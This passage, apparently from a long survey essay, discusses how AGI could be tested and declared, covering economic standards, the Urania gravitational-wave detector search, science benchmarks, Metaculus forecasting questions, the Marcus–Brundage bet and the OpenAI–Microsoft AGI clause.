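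The main disadvantage of this method is that nobody can repeat a trial exactly. Apple's reviewers may be stricter next month, and a later agent might find an account of the first trial online. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that fails 80% of the time could still succeed on its first attempt. Kapoor and colleagues warn against using such trials to compare models, since luck may affect the results more than the difference between the models does.

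Human help makes it harder to say how much the agent did. Someone also has to read the records, which can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (short pieces of text), and that reader can still miss things like the phone number. These trials are therefore best for finding out what a system can do under good conditions and how it fails. A tester could use a benchmark to measure a success rate, then use these trials to check whether that rate is a useful guide to performance outside the benchmark.

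### Problems with the economic standard

The economic standard is useful because people already agree, through prices and wages, on roughly what different kinds of work are worth. But those prices change when machines take over the work. In 1800, most Americans worked on farms. If someone had defined AGI then as machines that could do most economically valuable work, tractors and combine harvesters, which aren't intelligent, would have gone a long way towards meeting the definition.

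A tester could instead use the work that people are paid for at the time of the test. But as machines get good at translation, for example, the price of translation falls and people move into other jobs. The remaining paid work consists more and more of what machines can't do, so a system could keep improving without getting any closer to doing "most" of it. A tester can avoid this by fixing a list of jobs and their weights on a particular date, such as those of the American economy in 2025, but the list will gradually become less relevant.

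How companies use AI is a poor substitute for a test of its ability, because use also depends on laws and customs. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the spread of AI lags behind improvements in what it can do. In the app-store trial, Apple's rules required a human to approve publication, but that is not evidence that the agent couldn't have done this step itself. Profit is also a poor guide, because a company can make a great deal of money from a product that does only one thing. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft nevertheless used profit as a threshold for AGI.

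A collection of narrow systems might also meet the economic standard. Suppose a company builds 1,000 programs, each of which does one job better than people and can't do anything else. Together they might outperform people at most economically valuable work, but none would be general, and the company would have to build another program whenever a new job appeared. Nilsson anticipated this problem and wanted a single system that could learn any of thousands of jobs through teaching and practice, much as a new employee does.

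Andrew Ng's test makes it harder to pass off such a collection as a general system, because the judge chooses the work after the developer has finished building. However, the developer could add a program that routes each assignment to the right specialist, and the combined system would pass whenever the judge chose one of the 1,000 jobs. To rule this out, the judge could invent a job that nobody has done before and give the system a few days to learn it.

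## Inventing instruments and making discoveries as a test

Scientists regularly do tasks that nobody has done before, so one could test for general AI by asking a system to do science. The criticism that BIG-bench has no task like inventing a new instrument also applies to other benchmarks. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that questions with known answers can't show whether a system can produce new insights.

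*Brain in a Vat* (2023) argues that a longer list of tasks wouldn't help. If a system isn't generally intelligent after completing N tasks, there is no reason to think it will be after N + 1. The argument resembles the puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap, and it goes too far, since each extra task can add some evidence even if none is decisive. But the paper also suggests that a general agent should come up with new tasks, which no list of set tasks can test.

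### What a designer of LIGO had to know

Stuart Russell's example of such work is LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory. Gravitational waves are ripples in space that spread out when, for example, two black holes merge. LIGO splits a laser beam and sends the halves down two four-kilometre arms at right angles to each other. Mirrors send the light back, and the halves recombine. A passing wave makes one arm slightly longer and the other slightly shorter, by far less than the width of a proton, which changes how the halves combine. Einstein predicted the waves in 1916, but nobody detected one directly for about a hundred years.

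According to *Stuart Russell*, a profile by Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that supports his research, an AI system would have to know physics to invent the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO. It could not get that knowledge by studying earlier observatories of this kind, because there weren't any. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Russell says his group's core hypothesis is that a general-purpose system must have knowledge and reason with it.

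The LIGO example is a good argument against a system that can only imitate solutions it has been shown, but a weaker one against language models, which learn physics from textbooks and papers, much as LIGO's inventors did. LIGO no longer works as a test, because the training data of any model trained on the web includes explanations of how it works.

The feat consists of several steps, and testers could examine some of them separately.

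| Step | What LIGO required | How one might test it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Posing the question | Asking whether anyone could detect gravitational waves | Collect a system's research questions and see which prove fruitful, perhaps years later |
| Choosing a principle | Seeing that laser light could reveal tiny changes in length | Name something nobody can measure and have experts judge the proposed methods |
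| Designing | Arranging lasers, mirrors and detectors | Score the design in a simulator |
| Building | Making the mirrors, vacuum tubes and controls | Have the system direct technicians or robots |
| Ruling out noise | Telling a wave from an earthquake or a passing lorry | Hide fake signals in real data |
| Persuading others | Convincing sceptical physicists | See whether independent experts accept the result |

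In 2010, LIGO's leaders tested whether their team could rule out noise by secretly adding a fake signal to the data. The team analysed it and drafted a paper before learning that it was fake. Design is the easiest step to test, because a simulator can score a design within minutes. Posing a good question may be the hardest to test, because the question's value often becomes clear only after somebody has tried to answer it.

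### Detectors designed by a search program

The closest direct evidence concerns the design step. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a search program called Urania to look for better detectors than people had thought of. Just ten mirrors and beam splitters can form more than 100 million layouts, too many to examine one by one.

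Krenn and colleagues got around this with a template made of a grid of cells, most of which contain a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. Light enters from three sides of the grid, and a detector sits on the fourth. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so changing the numbers in the template can turn one layout into another. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers. With the right settings, the template reproduces the design of Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors.

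Urania kept a pool of thousands of designs and worked on 1,000 of them at a time. It picked a design, favoring good ones, altered it slightly, and then adjusted its numbers step by step to improve its score. If the result was better than the original, it replaced the original. Urania also tried removing parts that made no difference. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

It found more than 50 designs that outperformed Voyager in simulation. To make the comparison fair, Krenn and colleagues had first tuned Voyager's settings for each range of frequencies, so the improvement had to come from a different layout. The best design for studying what happens after two neutron stars merge was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. A detector that picks up signals from 4.1 times as far away covers about 69 times the volume of space (4.1³), so it could detect about 69 times as many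 such events.

Most of the designs the team examined had an unusual arrangement in which two lasers feed the arms separately. The design for general use needs two 36-watt lasers, compared with Voyager's single 152-watt laser. A computer search produced this arrangement, which is a new idea about instruments in the ordinary sense.

### What people had fixed in advance

Krenn and colleagues had already settled on laser interferometry and chose which astronomical events to look for. They built the template, set limits on each part, and wrote the scoring rule, which rewarded sensitivity and subtracted penalties for laser power that would damage the optics or overload the detector. The physics came from an existing simulator. This fits Russell's view that a designer's knowledge has to come from somewhere other than past detectors, but here people supplied that knowledge.

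The team also had to catch designs that scored well only because of gaps in its rules. The simulator calculated each design's sensitivity at 100 frequencies. When the team tried fewer, Urania found designs that worked extremely well at exactly those frequencies and no others. The score for the main search also left out thermal noise, the jitter caused by heat in the mirrors' coatings. When the team calculated this noise for its simplified designs, some had far too much, so it reran the optimisation with longer distances between the mirrors.

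People then had to work out why the designs succeeded. They gave up half of the neutron-star design's sensitivity to get a version they could understand. Nobody has built any of these detectors, and Krenn and colleagues say the designs still need detailed study of how to control them and how well they tolerate imperfections.

Urania therefore did well at one step in the table, and people did much of the work around it. It is no more general than Deep Blue. Krenn and colleagues say their approach can succeed wherever there is an enormous number of possibilities, a fairly fast and reliable simulator, and a well-defined goal. Russell's physicists had no simulator that could score the answer when they had to decide whether gravitational waves were worth looking for.

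A general system would be free to use a program like Urania, as Krenn and colleagues did. But it would have to come up with an idea as good as turning the choice between layouts into a matter of adjusting numbers. It would also have to notice that it had forgotten thermal noise. Programs that can't do this may still be very useful. *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (2026), an article in Nature, suggests that helping to design instruments might be AI's most important contribution to science.

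### Testing the other steps

Some tests isolate the reasoning behind experiments. In *BlackBoxQuery BBQ Bench*, a model has to identify a hidden mathematical function by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. Recent models outperformed the people who tried it, and Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 92.5%. When models failed, the likely cause was often that they had settled on a false hypothesis too early. Science is harder than this test because a real experiment can take a year and then be invalidated by an equipment fault, while the hidden function returns each output immediately.

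ARIA (2026), a British government agency that funds speculative research, uses invented worlds with their own laws, which a system called Albert has to discover. Within Albert, a Theorist agent proposes hypotheses, a Director agent picks one to test or decides to submit a final theory, and a Technician agent carries out the experiments. ARIA's *Can an AI scientist really discover knowledge* explains that separating these jobs helps people tell whether a failure came from a bad hypothesis, a poor choice of experiment or careless work.

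An invented world largely solves the problem of contamination because no textbook describes its laws, and the testers know the right answer because they made it up. However, Albert is given three to six instruments in each world and never has to invent one. The testers could change this by taking away an instrument the system needs and supplying parts from which it could build a replacement. They would then have a small-scale version of the LIGO problem with a known answer.

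*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) divides scientific work into stages and tests each one. On its "deep research" questions, which require many steps of reasoning about scientific material, models got the final answer exactly right only 10–20% of the time. Those models are now about a year old, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones. Even high scores at every stage wouldn't show that a system could do a whole project, because someone else has chosen the stages and supplied the right materials at the start of each.

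### Originality and knowledge cut-offs

An older proposal, the Lovelace test, concerns originality more than science. In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could not originate anything and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci turned her objection into a test. A system passes if it originates something that its designers can't explain from its design, according to the summary in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

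This test is flawed because the result depends on how well the designers understand their system. Krenn and colleagues know exactly how Urania searches, so Urania would probably fail, although it produced layouts that surprised them. Language model developers can't trace most of a model's sentences back to its parameters, so a model might pass with a mediocre limerick. The test was stricter when people wrote AI programs by hand and could usually explain what the programs did.

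A more promising idea is to train a system only on what people knew before some discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. For example, a tester could train a system only on text written before 2016, ask it for better designs for AI models, and check whether it proposes the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. This tests originality and gives the tester a known answer to compare with.

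It is hard to properly test whether a model trained only on text from before a discovery can make that discovery itself. A single footnote added later to an old book could give the answer away. The wording of the question could too, because the tester knows which approach worked. An earlier cut-off also leaves less text to train on, so a model that fails to discover general relativity from the physics of 1911 may have failed because it had too little training text.

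The tester also has to limit the number of guesses. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 designs and the transformer is one of them. If a laboratory needed a week to try each, it would need about 190 years to try them all, so a system that couldn't pick out the right design would save researchers little work. One success could also be luck, so a fair test would need many discoveries, including some less famous than these.

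Yin (2024) proposes seven tests in which an AI scientist must repeat past discoveries without relying on any human knowledge. The system must work out from observations of the sky that the planets go round the sun, find the laws of motion in a simulated environment, derive the equation for a vibrating string, and infer Maxwell's equations from simulations of electricity and magnetism. It must also invent numerical methods for solving certain equations, an efficient way to compress data, and fast ways to sort lists.

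Excluding human knowledge prevents a system from copying the answer, but it makes the test less like science, where people build on earlier work. Newton, for example, had read Kepler and Galileo. Russell argued that inventing LIGO required drawing on a great deal of existing physics. A system could pass all seven of Yin's tests without being able to read a physics paper, and none of the tests involves inventing an instrument.

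In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Michael Timothy Bennett treats intelligence as the ability to adapt and AGI as an artificial scientist, which makes science the definition of AGI and not only a test for it. He also rejects the idea of AI as a software mind separate from its surroundings, and defines a task as a body, an environment and a goal together. A system that can only write about experiments would then be at most part of a scientist, and any test would have to include its laboratory.

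Testing whether a system can invent instruments and make discoveries has an advantage over testing it on a list of professions, because a scientist has to deal with unexpected problems. But a good scientist may be bad at calming an angry customer or cooking dinner, so an artificial scientist might still be unable to do many tasks that people can.

### Grading work whose answer nobody knows

Asking for a real discovery avoids the artificiality of these tests, but there is no known answer to check the result against. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium cylinders, a kind of instrument he had invented. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing, and physicists eventually rejected his claim. A judge in 1969 might well have credited him with both an invention and a discovery.

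Mathematics is the easiest case, because Lean can check a proof of something nobody knew. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős (3%). Both solutions are small discoveries in the ordinary sense, and they cost at most about $10,000 each, including the money spent on the 66 failures.

Announcements by AI companies don't include a count of failures like this. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions or can break down. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. On 10 September, AGI Society wrote that the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny, and pointed out that what one system has done isn't evidence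 of what another can do. Even a correct proof would therefore not show that Astra could have found it.

Anyone can run Lean on a finished formal proof, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote it, so it matters less that one OpenAI model checked another. But people still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, because a mistake in a definition can result in a valid proof of a much easier problem.

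In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the model behind the Navier–Stokes claim. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. If most are correct, this is strong evidence that the model can do original mathematics. It is weaker evidence about how reliable the model is, because the manuscripts leave out its failed attempts. Mathematicians will also have to decide whether the theorems are interesting, since Lean can't check that.

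In experimental science it can be hard to say who made a discovery. Anthropic announced in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Anthropic may have described the enzymes accurately, but the test is meant to measure Claude's contribution, which depends on how much Claude had been told. A tester could avoid such disputes by recording everything a system receives before and during the work, including hints from people who already suspect the answer. An independent group could then give the same material to human scientists and see how far they get.

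### Whether the criterion asks too much

Most people never invent a scientific instrument or prove a new theorem. If AGI means a system that can do what a typical person can, a system's failure to invent LIGO is no evidence that it falls short of AGI. A critic who faults BIG-bench for lacking such tasks seems to be asking for more than human-level generality.

The reply is that Russell's standard covers groups of people, including the one that invented LIGO, so a system that meets it must be able to learn to do that kind of work. Morris and colleagues' scheme doesn't require this ability. The two sides may agree completely about what a system can do and still disagree about whether its failure to do such work matters.

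Even on Russell's standard, testers would have to allow a reasonable amount of time. LIGO's scientists needed decades, money for two observatories and many colleagues. If a system produced nothing comparable in a month, that would show little about its abilities. A test that lasted decades would be fairer, but its results would come too late to be useful.

Success is also ambiguous evidence of generality. Urania shows that a narrow program can do a large part of an inventor's work, and a system that proves theorems may be unable to run a shop. An invention is stronger evidence if the same system carried out most of the steps in the table, and stronger still if it has done this in unrelated fields.

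A more modest test would require the kind of invention that ordinary people can manage. AGI Society lists an old proposal called the Piaget-MacGyver Room, in which a system has to solve problems with whatever is in the room. Testers could ask for a way to measure, say, how fast a candle loses weight, and supply string, rulers, coins and other household objects, but no scales. They could give several small groups of adults the same task and objects, with the same afternoon to work, then check all the readings against a laboratory balance.

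## Forecasts, bets and contracts that must say when AGI has arrived

Forecasting sites need a settled answer on whether AGI has arrived to score their forecasters, and two companies need one if their licence ends when it arrives. Unlike a researcher proposing a test, they can't leave others to argue about the result. They need resolution criteria (the written conditions for declaring a question or bet settled) and someone to apply them.

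### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that collects people's forecasts and scores them for accuracy. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, wrote the older of its two main questions on general AI. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, used the term AGI without the "weakly". It required a single system to meet four conditions, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

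- It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for a program that judges can't tell from a person in typed conversation.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, the questions about what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. Its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
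- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", meaning that it can, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe what it is doing in the game. This excludes a bundle of separate programs that each meet one condition.

Matthew Barnett wrote the second question, on the "first general AI system", which requires more than the first. Manifold, a betting site that uses play money, has a market with the same conditions, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copied them from Barnett's question.

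| What the system must do | Where systems stand |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who try to unmask it | Some models have passed a 15-minute test |
| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware | No known public demonstration |
| Average at least 90% on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each | The best models reach the average, but may not reach 75% in each |
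| Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer | Unclear, because developers now rarely report scores on it |

Either question can resolve when someone demonstrates such a system or when its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it meets the conditions. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice can decide by majority vote. The official date is the day the system and its abilities first became public, which may be long before the ruling.

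### Why both questions are still open

Today's systems probably have most of the abilities on the older list. GPT-4.5 was more convincing as a human than actual people were in five-minute chats, and AI systems did very well on Winograd schemas years ago. A model that can solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems should have no trouble with the SAT.

The small print is harder to apply. The Loebner Prize no longer exists, so somebody has to decide which other Turing tests are "of the type" that would have won it. Old SAT exams are all over the web, and outsiders can't check how many are in a model's training data. If applied strictly, the limit on those exams might exclude almost every leading language model, however good it is at mathematics.

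Playing Montezuma's Revenge is the most doubtful ability on the list. In 2018, an OpenAI program found all 24 rooms, but it needed more than a billion frames of play, far more than the roughly 22 million in 100 hours at 60 frames a second. It also couldn't do anything else on the list. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a general model could now learn such a game much faster. But the ARC games are turn-based, whereas in Montezuma's Revenge a slightly late jump can kill the character.

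The forecasts also depend on when somebody runs the tests. A developer gains little from showing that a new model meets criteria listed in 2020, and nobody else is obliged to check.

On the newer list, the Ferrari and the two-hour test are real gaps, but the exam may be impossible to pass because of errors in its questions. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked. The system has to score 75% in every subject, so even an expert virologist might fail.

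The median forecasts have moved as follows.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Newest, later in 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

In August 2025, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was April 2027. By July 2026 it had moved 16 months later, although models had improved a great deal. That shift makes more sense if forecasters were judging ability and also learning that nobody was in a hurry to settle the question. Both medians then moved earlier, by about one year and two years.

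The newest forecasts on Metaculus are also very uncertain. Forecasters put a 50% chance on the first general AI system arriving between March 2028 and October 2036, and a 25% chance on it arriving later.

### The argument over Barnett's list

Barnett later called his criteria out of date and wrote another question that requires only a harder Turing test. The conversation must last at least two hours, all the judges and human participants must be experts on how AI systems fail, and everyone must try to make the machine lose. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

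This pass mark is lower than it sounds. Suppose judges face five people and one machine, each judge names the one they think is the machine, and the machine passes if half of them name a person. Random guessing would identify the machine one time in six, so the judges could identify it three times as often as chance and it would still pass. The test's difficulty therefore has to come from the two hours and the use of experts.

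Others object that hardly any human could pass such lists, and a definition of general intelligence that excludes nearly everyone seems mistaken. Barnett's four conditions are "all completable by at least some humans", but this might mean that a different person completes each one. Few people could score 75% in both law and medicine, solve 90% of a set of programming problems, and build the car.

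The same objection came up in an online discussion of a simpler standard, that an AI is general if it can replace people in more than half of all jobs. A critic said that nobody alive could do half of all jobs, so the standard tests for superintelligence. One participant replied that he could do more than half with about three weeks of training, if he understood every language. Another thought this depended on whether one counts workers or occupations. The first participant might be able to do the jobs that half of all workers have, since many people work as cashiers or on assembly lines, but not half of the distinct occupations in an official list.

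The critic is right that these standards require a wider range of abilities than a single person has. But a forecast can still be useful if its threshold is too high, provided readers know what the threshold is. A newspaper misleads them when it reports "AGI by 2030" without mentioning that the system must be able to assemble a model Ferrari.

### How wording changes the date

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when they expected two similar-sounding milestones. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when they can do the same for every occupation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports a median date of 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second.

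The forecasts put full automation 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with how the two are related. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts assigned the two questions to respondents at random, so the gap probably doesn't mean that one group was more optimistic. Slow adoption by employers shouldn't explain it either, because both questions were about what machines could do.

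The order of the questions may explain some of the gap. Respondents had to consider several occupations, such as surgeon, before giving a date for full automation. Thinking about a surgeon's whole working day may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. Some respondents may also have thought that an occupation involves something beyond its tasks, such as responsibility for the result.

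The 69 years between 2047 and 2116 is a larger gap than most disagreements between optimists and pessimists about AI, and someone could cite the same survey for either date. The high-level machine intelligence question also produced a 10% chance of arrival by 2027, so its median alone gives a poor idea of what the researchers thought possible.

### Waiting for experts to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, relies on expert judgement instead of a list of tests. It asks when most of its expert panel will agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a system must do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

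In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on this before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. FRI surveyed them in April and May, before the release of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The 2050 date assumes that people will agree by 2100 that AGI has arrived, so it is easily misread as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. An expert who gives an 80% chance of agreement by 2100 and, if that happens, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050, gives only a 40% chance of agreement by 2050.

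Resolving a question by agreement avoids several problems with Metaculus's lists. It doesn't require anyone to find old SAT papers or revive the Loebner Prize. The experts can take account of evidence that nobody foresaw, such as a model that scores very well on benchmarks but can't be trusted with a week's work. Developers also have no fixed test to train a system on.

The disadvantage is that forecasters have to predict the experts' judgments as well as AI progress. If experts raise their standards whenever AI improves, they may never agree that AGI has arrived, even when a system can do everything they once asked for. They might also agree too early because other respected people have done so. FRI's detailed definition should limit how far their standards drift, but testing a system in every mainly non-physical occupation would be an enormous job, so most panel members would probably have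 to rely on a general impression from the evidence they happened to know.

Agreement can also come years after AGI arrives, so FRI's question would be a poor trigger for a law or contract that must take effect quickly. It is still a reasonable way to learn what experts believe about the long term.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, who had earlier proposed five tasks for AGI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

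1. Watch a new film, follow its plot and answer questions about its characters.
2. Do the same with a new novel, including what the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
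6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description or by talking to a non-expert.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, again with little or no help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify.

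Most people couldn't do several of these tasks, and almost nobody could do the three prize-level ones. Brundage wins only if AI does eight of the ten, so it must do at least one of those three. Long before anyone wins the bet, it could therefore be clear whether AI has the general abilities of an ordinary person.

Judges should find some tasks much easier to rule on than others. They can look up whether a legal case exists, and a computer can check a formal proof. Ruling that a program is bug-free is harder, since it may run for months before anyone finds a bug. Deciding whether a book is good enough for a Pulitzer is harder still. The judges could enter it for the prize anonymously, but very few books win each year, so a loss would be weak evidence that it wasn't good enough.

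The bet between Marcus and Brundage must be settled on the last day of 2027, whereas a Metaculus question can stay open for decades while nobody runs the tests. The absence of a demonstration by then counts against Brundage. This deadline makes the bet easier to settle, but it also means Marcus could win either because AI systems lack the required abilities or because nobody tested them.

### The agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft

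The ruling on AGI with the most money at stake would have been made under Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract used the economic definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

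That definition left open who would decide when it had been met. VentureBeat quoted OpenAI as saying that its non-profit board, which then had six members, would determine when the company had "attained AGI". Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had licences that would not cover the resulting system, so the board could end Microsoft's access to new technology by declaring that the technology was AGI.

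Under a later, undisclosed agreement made in 2023, AGI would reportedly arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the report from The Information, which attributed this to documents OpenAI had given to investors. None of the companies' public statements on the partnership quoted here mentions the figure.

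The reported condition was that OpenAI's systems had the *ability* to generate $100 billion in profits. OpenAI and Microsoft could disagree about that for years before the money came in, whereas an accountant could say whether OpenAI had already earned it. The amount also depended on what OpenAI owed investors, which has nothing to do with what a machine can do.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Once the panel did so, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first, but it would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. In the announcement, OpenAI did not name the experts or explain how they would apply the definition.

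A panel made sense because OpenAI would save money if AGI came early, while Microsoft would gain if it came late. The agreement already limited the computing power Microsoft could use if it developed its own AGI with OpenAI's technology before OpenAI declared AGI. That limit was simpler to apply because engineers can measure computing power without agreeing about intelligence.

In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later, they amended the agreement again. Microsoft announced that it would keep a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI published the same terms.

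Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. They are probably right about the payments, which now have an end date that no declaration can change. But the announcement doesn't mention AGI or the expert panel, so it doesn't confirm that every provision involving them is gone. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI* (2026), a Chinese commentary, has stronger evidence, reporting that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists in September that the term AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement.

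OpenAI's mission still refers to AGI, but *Our structure*, the company's account of its governance, doesn't say who will decide when AGI has arrived. Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission could have raised that question, but the judge told the jury that it wasn't "a technical case", and The Information reported that the trial had avoided discussing AGI directly. The jury could consider whether OpenAI had broken its promises without first deciding what AGI is.

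### Scoring definitions by their use to a judge

Aguilera Briones proposes a framework for choosing a definition when someone has to make a public ruling. It doesn't try to find out what AGI really means. It rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- **Determinacy:** could competent judges agree on whether a particular system meets the definition?
- **Generality:** does it require breadth, over a range of tasks fixed in advance or under unfamiliar conditions?
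- **Autonomy:** does it say whether the system must set its own goals?
- **Standard of comparison:** does it say precisely which people or what level the system must match?
- **Stability:** would the same rule mean the same thing later, with no changes after the results are in?

| Definition | Determinacy | Generality | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people on cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
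| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human ability profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones doesn't add up these ratings, because a total would hide where a definition is weak. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who can change the rule. A company's interest in the outcome is a reason to want another judge, though it doesn't make the company's definition wrong.

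Stable criteria matter because a company that writes the standard after seeing its own system can hardly fail to meet it. The Decoder reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and that they said they would "define what that means" when the time came. Barnett did better by posting his new criteria as a separate question, so forecasts on the old question kept their meaning.

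Aguilera Briones alone chose the framework's criteria, picked the definitions and gave the ratings, and acknowledges that independent raters still need to test them. Some ratings are debatable. For example, the ability profile gets "high" for determinacy because it draws on a century of psychological testing, but Hendrycks and colleagues let graders choose their own tests. The ratings also depend on what the definition is for. A government that wanted an early warning of danger might accept a vaguer definition and more false alarms.

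Determinacy is the most important criterion for forecasts, bets and contracts. The charter's definition, which the 2019 contract shared, is rated only "partial" on this criterion. Judges could in principle measure how much valuable work a system can do, but doing so would be a huge task, and they would struggle to establish what a system could do in jobs where nobody had yet used it.

The question about weakly general AI does better, because it names its tests and sets numerical thresholds for three of them. It would probably still fall short of "high", because judges could disagree about which Turing tests count, and only the developer knows how many SAT exams were in the training data. Fewer people would accept this more determinate definition as AGI, since a system could meet all four conditions without being able to hold down a job.

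Appointing judges doesn't make a definition clearer. Metaculus can always get a majority from three voters, and the companies' expert panel would presumably have reached some decision, but different judges might have decided the other way. Before relying on a definition, one could test it by having several panels independently judge the same evidence about an existing system and counting how often they agree.

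## The AGI claims of 2026 set against the proposed tests

Several prominent people announced in 2026 that AGI had arrived, but none had been given the authority to decide this. Some were academics writing in a scientific journal, and others ran companies that sell AI or the chips it runs on. The proposed tests can settle only some of their disagreements.

### The exchange in Nature

In a 2026 essay in Nature, Chen and colleagues argued that current AI systems already have human-level intelligence, citing a "cascade of evidence" rather than one decisive test. Their critics Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that much of this evidence consists of benchmark results, including success at the Turing test. They describe Chen and colleagues' standard as broad performance at about human level, regardless of what happens inside the system.

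A cascade can be much stronger than any single piece of evidence in it. Suppose a system passes five tests, and a general system is twice as likely to pass each one as a system that isn't general. If the five results are independent, they multiply the odds that the system is general by 32. But if it passed all five for the same reason, such as having trained on similar questions, the last four results add almost nothing and the odds only about double.

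Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that developers increasingly train systems on the benchmarks, or on artificial data that closely resembles them, so the systems do worse in real settings that differ only modestly from the tests. In one medical study they cite, models kept giving accurate answers when key information was missing, but became unstable after minor changes to the data. They conclude that Chen and colleagues have mistaken benchmark success for flexibility, which is what the word "general" was originally meant to describe.

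They also object to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, even among photographs they had never seen. This doesn't show that pigeons can reason abstractly. In a more recent study, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently anyway.

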